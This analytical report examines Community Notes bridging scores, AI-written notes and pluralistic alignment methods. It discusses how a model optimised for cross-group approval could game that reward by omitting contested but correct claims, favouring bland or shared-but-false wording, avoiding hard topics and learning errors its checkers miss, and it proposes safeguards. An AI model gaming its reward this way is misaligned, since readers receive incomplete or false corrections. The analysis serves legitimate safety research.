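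How often this happens depends on how well approval tracks accuracy. The most favourable evidence comes from Allen and colleagues' study of COVID-19 vaccine notes. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022. The Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% were entirely accurate, 2% were partially accurate and 0.5%, or one note, were inaccurate.

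The study's scope was narrow, as only 657 of the 45,783 notes in the dataset dealt with COVID vaccination, and a co-author said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". Neither account states whether the sample contained only Helpful notes, and neither compares Helpful notes with rejected ones. So the study is good evidence that people wrote accurate notes on this topic, but weaker evidence that accurate notes were more likely to be approved.

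Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, did make that comparison, using 634 Helpful and 634 Not Helpful health notes from before the first AI note writer. GPT-4.1 judged whether each note's sources were relevant and, if so, whether the note represented them faithfully. Both checks were passed by 75.2% of the Helpful notes and 44.3% of the Not Helpful ones. Approval is therefore correlated with accuracy, though about a quarter of the approved notes failed one of the checks.

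Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluency for accuracy, but their audit didn't measure fluency, and raters may not have opened the links. A note can also fail the audit's checks and still be true. One failed note corrected a post claiming that, according to the American Heart Association, COVID vaccines had given 90% of vaccinated people an irreversible heart condition. The note may well have been right, but it linked to a general page on heart disease that didn't mention vaccines. The audit's stricter definition of accuracy probably explains much of the gap between 75% and the 97.5% in the vaccine study.

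*Fact-check?* (2026) provides a third comparison, covering all topics. It examines 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok to check. Among posts with a critical note, X displayed one on 27.5% of those Grok labelled false and 15.5% of those it labelled true. The share of individual ratings that were Helpful differed less, at 54.7% and 47.8% respectively. Raters seem to have been more divided over notes on posts labelled true, so the cross-group requirement probably helped keep those notes from being displayed.

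Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and Grok models also write many of the notes. A note on a true post can still be correct. Of the notes displayed on posts that Grok rated true, 37.4% addressed framing, context or minor details without disputing the central claim.

No known audit gives an error rate for the AI-written notes on X. CJR found numerous inaccurate ones but did not estimate how common they were, and Miller and colleagues evaluate the Community Writer by the status of its notes. The nearest substitute is another experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which models wrote notes for the same health posts and could search only the evidence available when the human author wrote. On the posts with Helpful human notes, 94.2% of the notes by OpenAI's o3 passed both of GPT-4.1's checks, but only 53.3% of those by Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, so accuracy varies a great deal between AI writers.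 o3's result is encouraging, though GPT-4.1 may be too lenient toward another language model's polished prose.

### Bland wording

Training only on the predicted intercept favours the bland style that Li and colleagues warn about, because any phrase that one side dislikes lowers the reward, and a phrase doesn't raise it by being lively or unusual.

There is little evidence yet on whether optimising for cross-group approval makes a model's writing bland. Li and Bakker's bot wrote notes that averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for human notes, and were two to three school grades harder to read and more negative in tone. Its notes seem heavy rather than bland, but the bot was instructed to be neutral, not trained on a bridging score, and averages can't show how similar its notes were to one another. Researchers could measure the similarity of the Community Writer's notes month by month.

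Uniform wording does little harm in a note that gives the date of a photograph, but it matters more in a consensus statement, where vague language can hide a disagreement.

Li and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty. This could backfire by pushing the model toward unfamiliar text, where the predicted scores are most likely to be wrong. Using novelty to choose which drafts people rate would be safer. For example, an AI note writer could reserve 5% of its submissions for unusual drafts that pass its accuracy checks. People would judge whether these drafts work, and their ratings would improve the predictor where it is weakest.

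### Leaving out the contested point

A model can also raise a note's score by deleting a sentence that one side objects to. Say a full correction wins approval from 85% of left-leaning and 45% of right-leaning raters, for an average of 65%. Without its most contested sentence, it wins 72% and 66%, for an average of 69%. The shorter note gets the higher reward even if the deleted sentence was the one that refuted the post, and everything left in the note may still be true.

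Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts and found no advantage in completeness for the AI notes. Raters ticked "missing key points" in 38.4% of critical ratings for AI notes and 39.0% for human notes. These figures count only the omissions raters noticed, so they would leave out the ones most effective at winning approval.

The same incentive affects which posts a bot chooses to write notes on. In R Street's data, 13.2% of AI notes on war and conflict became Helpful, compared with 19.9% of those on explicit misinformation, so a bot rewarded for each Helpful note does better by avoiding posts about war and conflict. R Street considers corrections on conflict and politics the most valuable to society and wants X to explore other scoring methods for them.

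Within a single note, developers could guard against omissions by having a separate model list the post's main claims before anyone writes a draft. The system would then reject any draft that skipped the central claim. If the list weren't fixed in advance, the system could drop a claim once it predicted that raters wouldn't like the correction.

### Errors that both groups share

Optimisation can make shared misconceptions more common in notes. Without it, they appear only as often as writers repeat them. If 75% of each side approves of a familiar but false explanation and 60% approves of the correct one, training will teach the model to give the false one.

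Nobody has shown how often such errors appear in text optimised for approval. Correcting them requires a source outside the ratings, such as primary documents or an expert.

### Changes in how people rate

Raters' habits may change as AI writes more of the notes. People who mostly see tidy notes with working links may stop opening the links, or they may tire of the style and start rejecting good notes. Either way, the same score would mean something different. The Community Writer's models learn from past ratings, and its own notes now receive over a fifth of all ratings, so a change in habits would also affect its next version.

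R Street's monthly figures show no clear shift so far. AI writers' share of new notes rose from 2.6% in October 2025 to 10.5% in February 2026, while the proportion of their notes that became Helpful stayed between 17.5% and 20.2%. But improvements in the bots could have masked stricter rating, and the data end in February, before Indicator found in May that AI accounts wrote half of the visible notes. R Street concludes that raters have adapted because they now decide on AI notes about as fast as on human ones, but faster decisions could equally mean that they check less.

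Li and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could consider whether a person or an AI wrote a note, or adjust its parameters so that polish doesn't outweigh substance. X would first need to measure how much raters' judgments have changed, and in which direction. Every few months, it could ask current raters to judge a fixed set of older notes that experts have already checked. If approval of the inaccurate notes rises, raters have become less careful.

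### Checks outside the score

#### Separate accuracy checks

Wu and colleagues require a note to cite relevant evidence and represent it faithfully before another model judges whether it is helpful. Checking in this order is better than adding an accuracy score to the reward, because a sum would let high approval make up for a false claim.

The two checks would remove 157 of the 634 Helpful notes in the audit, including some that were accurate but cited a poor source. A check also becomes less useful if the model is trained against it, because the model will learn to make errors that the checker misses. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training and have people verify a sample of its decisions. X's Screenshot Rejector already compares notes with their sources, but only for posts with pictures or video.

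#### Held-out human panels

Another safeguard is a panel of people from both sides whose ratings are never used for training or selection. Developers would show the panel notes written by successive versions of the model and stop optimising when the panel's approval stopped rising, even if the predicted score was still going up.

Such a panel is affordable for occasional tests. Based on the spread of ratings in Li and Bakker's data, it takes roughly 1,000 ratings per version to reliably detect a change of 0.05 in average approval. However, a developer who tries twenty versions and keeps the panel's favourite has begun to optimise against the panel, and the selection effect returns. Ordinary raters also miss some factual errors, so fact-checkers or subject experts need to judge accuracy separately.

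#### Adversarial critique

Li and colleagues' proposal to have one AI attack a note while another defends it would address persuasive errors most directly. In the earlier example, one rater in ten noticed that the polished note's source didn't support it. If the critique led six in ten to notice, the note's approval would fall from 0.72 to 0.32, far below that of the clumsy but accurate note.

The benefit depends on the critic finding real faults. A critic that makes every note look doubtful would also reduce approval of accurate notes, particularly on topics where one side is already suspicious. X could test this by taking notes that experts have checked for accuracy and showing the exchange to a random half of the raters. The critique is worth having if it lowers approval much more for inaccurate notes than for accurate ones.

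## How does bridging compare with other targets for pluralistic alignment?

Accuracy checks and human panels can stop a model from exploiting a bridging score, but they don't show whether cross-group approval is the right target. Pluralistic alignment is the wider effort to align models with people whose values differ, instead of with one average preference. Some researchers in this field use a different formula to combine people's approval, and others doubt that a model should always give a single answer.

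### One example, four formulas

Suppose 70% of raters belong to one group and 30% to another, and a model has to choose one of three answers.

| Answer | Majority approval | Minority approval | Population average | Group-balanced average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.20 | **0.725** | 0.575 | 0.190 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.360 | **0.60** |
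| S | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.698 | **0.630** | **0.368** | 0.46 |

P wins on the population average, which weights every rater equally. S wins on the group-balanced average, which weights every group equally. S also wins narrowly on Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the groups' approval rates, which ranks the answers in the same order as the product of those rates. Q wins on maximin, which counts only the approval rate of the least satisfied group.

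A Community Notes intercept resembles the group-balanced average, although in a real fit it leans somewhat toward the majority. S still ranks above P here unless the zero point of the viewpoint axis moves more than about two-thirds of the way to the mean rater. X also limits the note factor, but that limit would not exclude P, whose factor is −0.375.

Choosing between S and Q is a question of values. Switching from Q to S raises the majority's approval by 0.20 and lowers the minority's by 0.14. The group-balanced average favors S because the gain is larger than the loss. Maximin favors Q because it ranks answers by the approval of the worst-off group, so even an answer with approval of 0.99 from one group and 0.59 from the other would rank below Q. For consensus statements, Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas in which a higher α gives inequality more weight. Under these formulas,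 S scores higher than Q until α reaches about 1.3, after which Q scores higher.

Ordinary preference training doesn't necessarily maximise even average welfare across the population. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that it only reaches a point where the welfare effects of small changes in the training data average to zero across the data's sources. Maximum welfare would require the effect to be zero for each source separately, so giving some sources more weight could still leave people better off overall.

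### Harsh raters, missing zeros and strategic answers

The way people use a rating scale also affects the formulas differently. Suppose the minority is stricter and approves of everything half as often, so its rates for P, Q and S are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.23. The group-balanced average is now highest for P, at 0.525 compared with 0.515 for S. The product is still highest for S, because halving one group's approval halves every product. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this scale invariance as an advantage of Nash welfare. X's rater intercept corrects for a constant difference in leniency, but not for a difference in how strongly people react.

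However, Nash welfare depends on where the scale's zero is set. If researchers count only approval above 0.20, Q beats S by 0.160 to 0.156. Unlike approval rates, rewards learned from pairwise comparisons have no natural zero, because a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) set the zero by assumption and acknowledge that another choice might produce a different winner.

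Zhong and colleagues also give an example in which pooling everyone's preferences hides a compromise. Half of the population values answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pairwise vote is a tie, so the pooled data give an ordinary reward model no basis for favouring B. If developers keep the two groups' data separate, B scores highest on both the product and the minimum of the groups' values.

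But a group-balanced average is 0.5 for all three answers, so a bridging intercept wouldn't favor the compromise either. X's limit on the note factor might help, but only barely, because A and C would be exactly at the limit.

People can also try to manipulate any of these formulas. In the first example, the minority could report its approval of S as 0.30 instead of 0.46. That would lower S's group-balanced average to 0.55, and Q, which the minority prefers, would win. Under maximin, the majority could understate its approval of Q as 0.45 to make S win. Zhong and colleagues assume honest feedback, and they cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like theirs don't guarantee honesty.

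### Training for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned maximin into a training method. It first learns several reward models without being told which group each rater belongs to. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their assigned raters, and repeats until the groups are stable. At each step of training, the system finds the group with the lowest predicted reward and adjusts the language model to raise it. The objective is

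maximise: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

They argue for separate reward models because a single one must fail some people. They prove a lower bound on how far a single model falls short for a group, and this bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. A test with simulated raters showed the same pattern. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

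The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and compared its answers with those of the original model. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the MaxMin model won 57% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, while a model trained on a single reward learned from the ten-to-one data won 45%. Judged by the majority's preferences, the two models won 57% and 55%, so MaxMin training did not appear to make the majority worse off.

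That may be because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. People with opposite views on a policy would be harder to satisfy together. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and judged the final answers, on only 50 prompts. *MPO* (2025), which presents a way to mix models trained on different preferences that takes less compute, finds that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations.

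Chakraborty and colleagues warn that consensus-based methods may underrepresent marginalised groups. In the worked example, bridging gives the minority less than maximin does, but far more than the population average does. The risk is greater for a small group whose disagreement is unrelated to the main viewpoint axis, because the bridging score then does little to offset the group's small size. MaxMin-RLHF could protect such a group if developers look for enough groups to find it, but a very small or badly estimated group can then determine the outcome for everyone.

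### Showing a range, taking a side or matching a population

All four formulas select one answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims that allow for more than one:

- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
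- **Steerable pluralism:** The model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a political outlook or a school of ethics.
- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of the population gives a certain answer, so does the model, 30% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues give Community Notes as an example of seeking consensus among a "jury". In their terms, a bridging score is a welfare function (an aggregation rule).

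To compare these aims with bridging, we can add an answer R that 20% of the majority and 95% of the minority approve of. A distributional model might give P 70% of the time and R 30% of the time. On average, 72.5% of the majority and 42.5% of the minority would then approve of the answer they saw. Approval would be higher in both groups if the model always gave S. A steerable model could instead give each group its favourite answer and get 95% approval from both, but the groups would then be reading different texts.

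In Stray and colleagues' survey of political answers, steering would have gained much less, since giving each side the answer written for it would have raised approval by about 0.06 over the balanced answers. Choosing at random between the two partisan answers would have lowered approval to about 0.61 on both sides.

The balanced answers in that survey gave each side a paragraph, so they come close to Overton pluralism. An answer can therefore show a range of views and also win approval across groups, although conservatives' reaction to the balanced answers on abortion suggests that the two goals sometimes conflict.

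Each aim also requires a judgment that the model's users may dispute. Overton pluralism requires deciding which answers are reasonable, and a generous list can make a fringe view look like an equal alternative. With steering, developers have to decide which perspectives to refuse, and the results can be stereotypes. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population for a distributional model to match, and such a model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

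Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared models' answers before and after this training with human answers to a personality questionnaire and to surveys from Japan, the United States and Germany. The trained model was further from the human distribution in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Gemma 7B and US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a bridging reward could well have the same effect, since it also pushes the model toward one kind of answer.

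Steering needs information about what a user wants. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each person as a mixture of a few prototype preferences, learned from many people's choices. A new user can then be placed among the prototypes after making a handful of comparisons. This resembles the rater factor on X, but PAL uses a person's position to match their taste rather than to discount it.

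### A set of statements that represents everyone

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to write several statements that together represent a population. It treats the task as an election with unlimited candidates, because a language model can write a new statement at any time.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The system writes several candidates and predicts how every person would rate each one. To find a statement that some group of 20 would rate highly, it chooses the candidate whose 20th-highest predicted rating is best. It then removes the 20 people who like that statement most and repeats with the other 80.

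If the predictions and the search for candidates were perfect, the result would satisfy balanced justified representation. Under this condition, each statement is assigned to about n/k people, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements. There must also be no group of at least n/k people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below that level.

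With a 70% majority and a 30% minority that each hold one clear view, the process would give the majority three statements and the minority one. The fifth would have to serve the ten people left over from each side. With only two statements, a group would need 50 members to have a guarantee, so the minority would have none. The guarantee also requires only that one member of the group have a good enough statement.

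#### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. They asked 100 Americans for detailed opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the statements and predicted the ratings. Of the five statements, three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

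A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the ratings. Eighty-four participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The mean rating was 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The algorithm probably accounts for only a small part of this result. A baseline in which GPT-4o read all the opinions and wrote five statements at once reached 78 people, with a mean of 5.15. Choosing the best assignment after seeing the ratings also raises the scores of both sets. The algorithm's statements did leave smaller groups dissatisfied. The largest group that would have preferred the same statement from the other set, in the sense of the condition above, had five members, compared with nine for the baseline. A violation would have required 20.

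The predictions were fairly good for simulated ratings. GPT-4o's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by 0.93 points on average. When two people rated the same statement differently, it correctly predicted who rated it higher 83% of the time. But it had a lot of information about each person, because participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey and had already rated four other statements.

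#### Dividing up the words

Five statements of equal standing can still mislead if they differ in length. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title, therefore divides up a fixed number of words rather than a fixed number of statements. In a 100-word summary, a united 70% majority would get about 70 words and a united 30% minority about 30. This also partly addresses the false balance that can affect Overton pluralism, since a view held by one person in ten would take up a tenth of the space.

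Their method has a guarantee that weakens gradually as the language model's errors grow. If the model's predicted ratings can be off by β points, a group's guaranteed satisfaction can fall by 2β, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss. If the model finds statements with only a fraction γ of the best possible statement's support, a group must be 1/γ times as large before the guarantee applies. For example, if γ is 80%, a threshold of 20 people rises to 25.

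Boehmer and colleagues tested a working version, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE had the highest average satisfaction score on all four datasets, between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. Its advantage over simpler methods was statistically significant in 14 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o produced these scores, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, and no people rated the results. The abortion pilot therefore remains the better evidence that people feel represented by such a set.

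### A set of reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep disagreement in the reward instead of the text. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as

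average of (weighted share of reward models − share of people)²

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a single reward model that picks A has an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. A pair of models has no error if the one that prefers A has a weight of 0.7 and the one that prefers B has a weight of 0.3. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of how many people there are.

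Up to eight reward models were trained on each of four datasets. In every dataset, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. Using more than about six brought little further improvement. The models in each set ranked answers differently from one another. The preferences in one dataset came from AI models.

The baseline was rather easy to beat. An ordinary reward model can also predict that 70% of people will prefer A, so a single model doesn't have to treat every majority as unanimous. The case for a set of reward models is stronger when it comes to training the language model, because training on one reward tends to amplify the majority's favourite. Halpern and colleagues tested this stage only indirectly. They had the reward models rank 100 answers from one fine-tuned model, but didn't train that model on any of the rewards.

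This method needs no rater identifiers, so it works on datasets where bridging is impossible. But without identifiers, it can't tell which votes came from the same person. Suppose people split evenly over one pair of answers about taxes and another about immigration. The votes look the same whether both questions divide people into the same two groups or the splits are unrelated. Different sets of reward models can fit these votes equally well, so developers can't assume the models represent real groups or use them to calculate a reliable bridging score.

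Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This could filter out extreme views, but also the views of a coherent minority. If 10% of people disagree with the other 90% on every pair, a reward model for that minority disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's model, so the procedure could treat the minority's model as an outlier.

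### Benchmarks and newer work

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks for distributional pluralism. Both compare a model's answers with survey results. These benchmarks can't show whether bridging is better or worse than another target, because a model could match the surveys perfectly and still be unable to write a note that both sides accept.

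Training models to present a range of views is becoming simpler. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with separate models for different communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

No study seems to have tested bridging directly against these alternatives yet. Such a test could produce a bridging answer, a maximin answer, an overview of reasonable views and a proportional set of statements for each of several contested questions. People from every group would rate how much they approve of each text and how fairly it presents their own view, and experts would check its accuracy. Measuring approval alone would favour bridging, because bridging optimises for approval.

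### One shared text or several?

Bridging suits cases where everyone has to see or sign the same text. A Community Note is the clearest example, since readers mainly need to know whether the post is misleading. Proportional representation would work poorly here because a false claim that 30% of people believe would get 30% of the space. A joint letter to a government also needs a single wording that its signatories can defend. In both cases, producing a set of statements would only postpone the decision about what to say.

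Bridging is less suitable for finding out what people think or helping someone think through a moral question. In the abortion pilot, participants rated all ten statements from the two sets 2.74 on average, compared with 5.31 for the statement assigned to them. A single statement might have scored better than 2.74 if its author had aimed for common ground, but it couldn't have said both that abortion is a right and that it is wrong. Anyone who read only that compromise would learn little about either position, and the smaller side's reasons would be the easiest to leave out.

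A chatbot can often avoid the choice by describing the main positions on a contested question and stating the facts they share. Cross-group ratings would still be useful. Developers could ask each side whether the answer states its position fairly, and ask both sides about the factual parts, instead of asking whether people approve of the whole answer. An answer could then pass even if conservatives and liberals each dislike half of it.

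Fish and colleagues suggest checking a generated set of statements by having participants vote on it alongside statements that other participants wrote. Organisers would adopt the set only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough group that the set had neglected. A minority could then object if a language model had misread its views, which it cannot do when the model only predicts its approval privately.
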